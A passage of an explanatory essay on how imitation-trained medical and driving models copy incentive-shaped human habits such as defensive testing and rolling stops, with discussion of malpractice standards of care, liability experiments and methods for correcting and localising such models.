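3. **Vary the law and the payment in prompts,** if the model reads text. A few hundred cases are enough to begin with. A reaction shows which incentives deserve more work, but the audit should not stop because there was none.
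4. **Measure the yield of the extra tests.** If they find enough disease to justify their cost where the hospital will use the model, their origin is of mostly academic interest. For a car, the auditor could count near misses instead.
5. **Compare versions from before and after the later training.** If the excess appears only afterwards, the graders and their instructions are a better place to look than the original text.
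6. **Train on each regime separately.** This gives the best evidence that the data caused the trait. The developer can use a smaller model to save money, though a larger one may not behave in the same way.
7. **Trace the trait to groups of records.** By this stage the auditor knows which regime to look at, and one retraining without its records can confirm or refute the attribution.

Outsiders can usually complete the first and third steps and, with a hospital's help, the fourth. The last two generally require the training data, which only the developer has in most of the cases.

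## Whether to remove the trait, and how to fit one model to several jurisdictions

An audit can show that a model copied a trait from people responding to an incentive, but the model's owner must still decide whether to remove it. For example, the clone tests patients who have at least a 2% chance of disease. Raising that threshold to 5% is easy to defend in a hospital where patients cannot sue. In the hospital that supplied the clone's data, however, doctors still face lawsuits. Dropping the tests there would save a net 2,000 for every 1,000 patients with a 3% chance of disease, but the doctors would lose legal protection worth 4,500.

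The 4,500 that doctors save is not enough reason for this hospital to keep tests that cost 2,000, because most of it is damages that doctors or their insurers would otherwise pay to patients. Only the rest, such as lawyers' fees and the distress of a trial, is a saving for everyone taken together. If the rest is a third of the 4,500, dropping the tests is still a net gain, because it saves 2,000 and loses 1,500. But the doctors would be worse off, and they decide whether to follow the software.

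### Reasons to remove it

A copied habit may be illegal, besides benefiting the demonstrator while harming others. A police officer may excuse one driver for rolling slowly through an empty junction, but a company that sells tens of thousands of cars that do the same has made the behaviour a policy. Tesla, for example, had to recall its rolling-stop function.

A model also spreads a habit further than any demonstrator could. A patient whose first doctor orders tests too readily may see a second who doesn't, but a model applies the same threshold in every hospital that uses it. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), call this a diagnostic monoculture. They worry that if all doctors act on the same mistaken advice, there will be no records from which to learn a better answer. A monoculture would also make incentive-shaped traits harder to detect, because detection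 relies on comparing people who decide differently under different rules.

Imitation can even make the habit more common. Suppose 60% of doctors scan a certain kind of patient, and software trained on their records always recommends the most common choice. It recommends the scan for all such patients. If half of the doctors who would have skipped it follow the advice, the share who scan rises to 80%. The next version, trained on those records, gives the same advice, and if half of the remaining doctors follow it, the share reaches 90%.

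### Reasons to keep it

Other people may rely on the habit. Merging drivers, for example, expect others to leave gaps of a certain size. Where nearly everyone rolls through stop signs, the driver behind may be slow to brake for a car that stops fully. This seems a good reason for the car to brake early and gently, but not to break the law by rolling through.

Speed is a harder case, because a car that keeps to 50 km/h among cars doing 60 adds to the differences in speed that make crashes more likely. However, other drivers also adjust to the automated cars. Suppose people drive halfway between the 60 they would like and the average speed of the traffic. If a fifth of the cars are automated and keep to 50, the average falls to about 57, but if they match the traffic, it stays at 60. Matching therefore makes most sense for the first few automated cars on a fast road, less for a large fleet,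 and very little on a residential street, where the people most at risk are on foot.

A habit may also reflect information that the records lack. Suppose 1,000 patients all have a 3% chance of disease according to their records, but doctors can see that 200 of them look ill. Those 200 have an 11% chance, and the other 800 have a 1% chance. The doctors test only the 200, which is right even with a 5% threshold. An engineer who sees tests at a recorded risk of 3% may mistake them for defensive medicine and remove them all. With the earlier values for benefit and cost, removing them saves 1,000 in testing but misses 22 cases worth 2,200.

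But a custom can last a long time without containing any such knowledge. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, recalls that cancer surgeons were once so sure of radical mastectomy, a disfiguring operation for breast cancer, that they delayed clinical trials of it for decades. The operation turned out to be worthless. Before removing or keeping a habit, a hospital would do well to check what the extra tests find and what happens to patients who go without them.

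Even if the check shows that a habit is wasteful, a doctor who gives it up may be easier to sue. How much easier depends on the standard courts use to judge the doctor's care.

### When custom defines negligence

A patient who sues for negligence must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. In most other fields, common practice is only evidence of what the law requires. The best-known American authority is the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, about a tugboat without a working radio to receive storm warnings. Carrying one was not yet customary, but Judge Learned Hand found its absence negligent because a whole trade may be slow to adopt a useful device. In a later case, he compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it was expected to prevent. In the testing example, that comparison requires a test when pB ≥ c, which is when p is at least 5%. This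 is also the best threshold for patients.

Courts long treated doctors differently and let their customary practice set the standard. Peters argues that they did so because they did not want lay juries to judge medical practice and because they trusted doctors to put patients before income. In 2017 Wisconsin's Supreme Court affirmed a decision under which customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective".

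Where courts judge negligence by customary practice, defensive medicine can sustain itself. If nearly all doctors test patients whose chance of disease is 2% or higher, a doctor who doesn't test a patient with a 3% chance has departed from custom and may lose in court, even if the test was not worth its cost. Each doctor then has a reason to test because the others do. A developer who corrects the model's testing threshold does not change that incentive.

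Peters thinks the trust in doctors is out of date. He cites studies showing that doctors who own a laboratory or X-ray facility order far more of its tests than doctors who don't. He also quotes the physician David Eddy, who warned that measuring what practitioners do and calling it the standard would carry "a high risk of installing an inappropriate practice as the standard of care". A behaviour clone is close to such a measurement, so a hospital that disciplines doctors for departing from the clone's advice would be treating common practice as the standard, as Eddy warned against.

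Doctors seem to adjust their practice to the standard courts judge them by. Under the old locality rule, courts compared a doctor only with others in the same or similar communities. Most later moved to a national standard, at least for specialists. Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, found that after states adopted national standards, the gap between state and national rates of various treatments and tests shrank by 30–50%.

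That is a much larger response than most studies of malpractice reform have found. In an NBER working paper, Frakes and Jena suggest that caps on damages and similar reforms have less effect because they leave custom as the standard, so doctors have little reason to change what they do. The same reasoning may apply to the emergency-care reforms in Texas and two other states, which made lawsuits harder to win but left the standard in place.

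### The American Law Institute's newer standard

The American Law Institute is a private organisation that publishes "restatements", which summarise American law and are sometimes also meant to improve it. Courts need not follow them but often cite them. The institute's members approved its first restatement devoted to medical malpractice in 2024, according to the project page for the *Restatement of the Law Third*.

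Its section 5 defines the standard of care as what similar providers regard as competent, whereas the older rule defined it as what they customarily do. Suppose 90% of doctors order a scan for a certain kind of headache, but most of them would agree that a competent doctor could leave it out. A doctor who left it out would fall below the standard under the older rule but meet it under section 5. To learn what doctors regard as competent, developers could ask them which omissions they would accept in a colleague. A model trained on the answers might recommend less defensive medicine than one trained on the doctors' orders.

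Peters welcomes the section because custom no longer binds the jury. Hall, who helped draft the restatement, stresses in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (2026) that professional opinion still binds it. If doctors agree on what competent care requires, a jury may not replace their view with its own. The new standard therefore helps where doctors know that a test is defensive, but offers little help where the profession has sincerely come to regard the test as good medicine.

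In section 6(b), on clinical guidelines, Hall gives the example of a doctor who follows a federal task force's advice that women at ordinary risk need a mammogram only every two years. After waiting 20 months, a patient learns that she has advanced breast cancer, and sues. The guideline can be enough for a jury to find that the doctor met the standard of care, although the patient can still argue against it. If she relies on the American Cancer Society's advice to screen every year, she also needs an expert witness, because more than one approach may be acceptable.

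A model that follows an authoritative guideline could therefore give its users some legal protection when it recommends less care than is customary. In *The Evolving Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, Sharma, McKenna and Brenner (2025) expect the new malpractice standard to reduce defensive medicine in this way, and cite guidelines that advise against imaging for uncomplicated sinus infections. They offer no data on whether doctors have begun to order fewer scans.

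The change may be modest in practice. Peters estimates that nearly half of the states had already abandoned the custom-based standard, and that many others ignored it at trial. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) predicts that many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now. Its co-author Daniel Aaron said in Medical Economics' *The new standard for medical malpractice* (2025) that a doctor would very rarely be liable for doing what every other doctor does. The ALI Adviser reported in April 2026 that the US Supreme Court had cited the restatement, but in a free speech case, so the citation is little guide to how courts will use the restatement in malpractice cases.

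### Following or rejecting a model's advice

Legal scholars had warned that doctors would increase their legal risk by following software that recommends unusual treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) by having about 2,000 American adults read about a cancer patient harmed by her treatment. The software had recommended either the standard dose of a drug (900 mg) or a non-standard one (4,500 mg), and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

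Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely on medical experts whom they appoint themselves. The table gives the average ratings. (The paper prints the third figure for German doctors as 60.07, an obvious misprint for 6.07.)

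| Who judged | Standard advice, accepted | Standard advice, rejected | Non-standard advice, accepted | Non-standard advice, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |

All four groups gave their lowest rating to doctors who rejected standard advice. When the advice was non-standard, they gave similar ratings to doctors who accepted it and doctors who rejected it.

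These results suggest that a clone that keeps the defensive habit may make it legally riskier for doctors to give it up. Suppose doctors customarily test when the chance of disease is at least 2%, and a patient has a 3% chance. An unaltered clone recommends the test, so a doctor who leaves it out and misses the disease has rejected standard advice. If the developer raises the threshold to 5%, the clone advises against the test, and the same doctor has accepted non-standard advice. In the American samples, that change raises the doctor's rating from 3.87 to 5.09 or from 4.74 to 5.16. It lowers the rating of a doctor who orders the test anyway and whose patient comes to harm, from 5.77 to 4.55 or from 5.45 to 5.03.

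The experiments concerned the dose of a drug, and jurors may judge a missing test more harshly. The benefit of accepting standard advice was 1.90 points in the first American sample but only 0.71 in the second, so the size of the effect is uncertain even for that one story. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses, and most cases settle before trial.

Froomkin and colleagues expect doctors to face growing pressure to follow software. They argue that once software diagnoses better than doctors, malpractice law will require hospitals to use it, and a doctor who overrides it will take a very large legal risk. They propose making meaningful participation by a doctor part of the standard of care. Their account of electronic monitoring of babies' heartbeats during labour is a warning about acting too early. Courts treated the monitoring as standard care after promising first studies, and malpractice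 verdicts continued after later studies had undermined those findings.

Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, disagrees that better statistics are enough, and argues that doctors should have a duty to rely on software only if institutions have endorsed it and doctors can get enough information about it to judge when it applies. That condition would be especially useful for traits shaped by incentives, because a hospital could refuse to endorse a model until its developer disclosed where the training records came from and how the doctors in them were paid.

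According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), using medical AI is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent. The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. If using it becomes customary, the spread of the scan from 60% to 90% of doctors would be a legal problem as well as a medical one, because under a legal standard based on custom, the software's influence would have helped turn the scan into a duty.

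### Who should decide

The developer can change the model and knows what went into it, but if it fears lawsuits over missed diseases, it has a reason to keep the testing threshold low. A hospital knows its patients and equipment better, but its doctors get legal protection from testing, and sometimes a fee for each test. Drivers have a similar conflict of interest, because speeding saves them time while pedestrians bear much of the risk. Regulators can act for the pedestrians, though companies lobby regulators, as Tesla did during its European approval.

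Patients can decide some of this for themselves. A patient who values early detection very highly may reasonably want a test at a 3% chance of disease, and a doctor can offer it. But a patient whose insurer pays has little reason to consider the cost, and a pedestrian cannot choose the software in a passing car.

It seems best to divide the decision. Legislatures and regulators should set the limits that no user may change, such as whether a car must stop fully. Hospitals, together with patients and whoever pays for care, should decide how much benefit justifies a test. Developers should publish their model's default threshold and the regime its records came from, because a hospital that doesn't know the threshold is 2% can't easily object to it. People who gain from a defensive or profitable habit should give evidence about it but should not make the final decision, which is roughly the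 power that the custom-based standard of care gave doctors.

### Ways to change the model

| Method | What it needs | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Filter or reweight the data | A way to recognise the trait in the records | Skills that appear mainly in the discarded records |
| Add penalties to imitation | A measurable definition of the unwanted act | Useful acts that fit the same definition |
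| Reinforcement learning on a stated objective | Values for each benefit and harm, and a simulator or outcome data | Anything the objective leaves out, such as local conventions |
| Put fixed legal rules on top | Correct detection of the rule that applies | Cases where the law has exceptions |
| Tell the model its jurisdiction | Records or written rules from each place | Behaviour in places unlike any in the data |

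**Filtering** suits habits that are visible on video, such as rolling stops, though full stops may be so rare that each needs a training weight in the thousands. Nothing marks which scans doctors ordered to avoid lawsuits, so a hospital would have to filter by legal regime instead. It could, for example, keep only the orders that American military doctors wrote for soldiers, who cannot sue, but the model would then have little training data on elderly patients.

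**Penalties** have a long history in driving. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a network at the self-driving company Waymo on about 60 days of continuous expert driving. Imitation alone was not enough, so they minimised

w_imit × (distance from the expert's driving) + w_env × (collisions, leaving the road and other bad events).

The experts never crashed, so the collision penalty had almost no effect at first. The researchers therefore shifted some recorded paths by up to half a metre and turned the car's heading, which produced artificial collisions for the network to learn from.

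Even then, the network still hit a parked car in about half of the simulated trials, and halving the weight on imitation did not help. Switching imitation off completely for a random half of the training examples cut collisions to about 10% of trials. When following a slow car, however, the new network twice tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road.

An incentive-shaped habit should be harder to penalise than a collision. No expert in the data demonstrated crashing, but thousands of drivers demonstrate rolling stops, so imitation and the penalty pull in opposite directions on the same examples. A small calculation shows what happens to medical tests. Let q be the share of similar patients whom doctors test and ŷ the probability the model gives to testing. If the developer adds a penalty of 1 × ŷ to the usual imitation loss, the best value is

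ŷ = 1 − √(1 − q).

The penalty reduces a test that doctors order for 50% of similar patients to 29%, but reduces one they order for 99% only to 90%. It mostly removes tests on which doctors disagree, whether or not those tests are useful, and rarely removes a defensive scan that nearly every doctor orders.

Developers also need a suitable way to score the corrected model. Agreement with experts can mislead them, as it did with Watson. Bansal and colleagues found that their pure imitator predicted the experts' paths more accurately than their final network but drove much worse.

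**Reinforcement learning**, in which a model learns by trial and error to score well on a stated objective, does not need demonstrators. Wang and colleagues' Boston clone improved greatly in Singapore by practising on the local map without recordings of local drivers. However, the objective is hard to write. If it penalises only missed diagnoses, the best policy is to test everyone, which is more defensive than any doctor. For a single decision such as a test, a simpler alternative is for the model to estimate only p, the patient's chance of disease, and for the hospital to recommend the test when pB ≥ c, with values of B and c that it has chosen openly. This still requires an accurate p, which is hard to learn where doctors tested few people.

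**Fixed rules** can override what the model learned. Bansal and colleagues suggested restricting their network's choices while it drives so that it never exceeds the speed limit. A rule like this is easy to inspect, but the model keeps the underlying habit, so the car returns to its learned speed when the software mistakes a 30 km/h zone for a 50 zone. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, add that writing all traffic law as logical formulae is impractical because there are too many rules and exceptions.

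Adding a jurisdiction label changes the policy from π(a | s) to π(a | s, j), where j is the jurisdiction whose rules apply. This fits the model to each regime in its records, but the defensive habit remains wherever patients can sue. A hospital could remove the habit by giving the model the label of a place without lawsuits. But that label also stands for everything else about the place, such as younger patients or salaried doctors. Separate labels for liability, payment and guidelines would be better if these vary independently in the data. If every hospital without lawsuits also pays salaries, the model cannot learn which of the two affects treatment.

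### Moving to a country with little local data

*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) reports that general driving models still perform much worse in unfamiliar surroundings. It recommends adjusting only a small part of the model for each new city, using a little local data. It also recommends replaying old examples during training, because the adjustment can make the model forget what it learned elsewhere.

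For countries that drive on the left, developers can easily make training data by mirroring recordings from countries that drive on the right. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) trained American steering models on mirrored recordings, then tuned them on real left-hand driving. Training on mirrored data alone led to misinterpretations, but doing so before tuning cut the squared steering error by 15.8% in one network and 7.2% in another, compared with tuning the original American model. Mirroring changes only the side of the road, so drivers' habits, such as rolling stops, remain in the data.

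*RoCA* (2025) uses the model's uncertainty to choose the most informative recordings for tuning, which reduces the amount of local data needed. This is sensible for unfamiliar road layouts, but it may miss copied habits. If a model rolls through stop signs with complete confidence, its uncertainty will not indicate that it needs more stop-sign examples.

Another approach adjusts the model during use. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* applied this to SparseDrive, the planner trained only in Boston. The adjustment helped much more in one district of Singapore than in another. In One-North, the share of planned paths that would have led to a collision fell from 0.45% to 0.25%, but in Holland Village it fell only from 0.51% to 0.47%, which closed 8% of the gap with Boston.

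Li and colleagues tried to adapt driving with no local recordings at all, by giving a language model the local driver's handbook. Their system, LLaDA, works in four steps:

1. It receives the current plan, a description of the scene and any unexpected event, all in words. The plan might be to turn right at a red light, and the event a honk from another car.
2. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, picks keywords from this information.
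3. The system finds the paragraphs of the handbook that contain those keywords.
4. GPT-4 reads them and revises the plan. In New York City, where drivers may not normally turn right on red, it tells the car to wait.

The researchers tested LLaDA with a planner tuned on Singapore recordings and moved to Boston. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path fell from 0.63 to 0.62 metres, and the collision rate fell from 0.58% to 0.56%. Gains this small could be due to chance. The test was also poorly suited to the question, because most moments of driving don't depend on a rule that differs between the two cities. It also scored the planner by its distance from Boston drivers, so if a driver rolled through a stop sign, a plan that obeyed the handbook would have counted as an error.

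In a separate survey, 24 people judged eight of LLaDA's instructions, and about 70% of their answers said that the instruction strictly followed the local law. A summary of the law can still mislead by leaving out part of a rule. In one published example, LLaDA tells a driver on a German motorway to move right when an emergency vehicle approaches. In slow or stationary traffic, German law requires drivers in the leftmost lane to move left and the others to move right, so that a corridor opens between them. The system was also too slow to control a moving car, though faster language models may solve that problem.

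### One model in many jurisdictions

A model given both a driving handbook and recordings of local drivers will sometimes get contradictory instructions, because people don't always drive as the law requires. The developer has to decide which takes priority, and a reasonable order is to obey the law where it is clear and follow local drivers where it leaves a choice, such as the size of a merging gap. Medicine allows more local variation. According to the Healthcare Perspectives Blog, the American Law Institute's list of relevant circumstances includes the available resources, and Hall notes that location can still matter for this reason. A model may therefore properly recommend less imaging in a rural clinic without a scanner, but it should not do so merely because doctors there have always ordered less.

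Places with little data inherit the habits of places with a lot. Suppose that most of a model's records come from a country where doctors test from 2%, and that in a smaller country they test from 5%. If training gives the common pattern as much weight as 1,000 local records, a country with n records of its own ends up with a threshold of

(5n + 2 × 1,000) / (n + 1,000) per cent.

With 100 local records, that is about 2.3%, and with 10,000 it is about 4.7%. The model mostly applies the larger country's defensive medicine to the smaller country, even though it has a label for the smaller country. Giving local records more weight would help, but a threshold estimated from 100 patients is unreliable. A hospital there would probably do better to set the threshold itself.

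A right turn on red that is legal in a suburb may be illegal a few hundred metres away, so a self-driving car needs an accurate position and an up-to-date record of which rule applies where. Near a border, it can follow the stricter rule unless the two contradict each other, as they do where traffic changes sides of the road. When a doctor treats a patient in another state by video, the software must determine which state's law governs the visit. Rules also change over time, so labelling data only "China" would mix prescriptions from before and after hospitals lost their profit on drugs.

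Collecting more local data does not remove the effect of incentives, because local people respond to them too. Recordings from Brussels would teach a car how people drive there, including how far they exceed 30 km/h when no police are about. Local data can also make a model look better adapted than it is. Poh and colleagues show that two models trained on drives through a wide, unmarked junction in Boston followed the one path those drives had taken. When the researchers kept that area out of the training data, one of the models turned right and drove off the road. A developer who records a few routes in a new country should therefore test the car on other streets.
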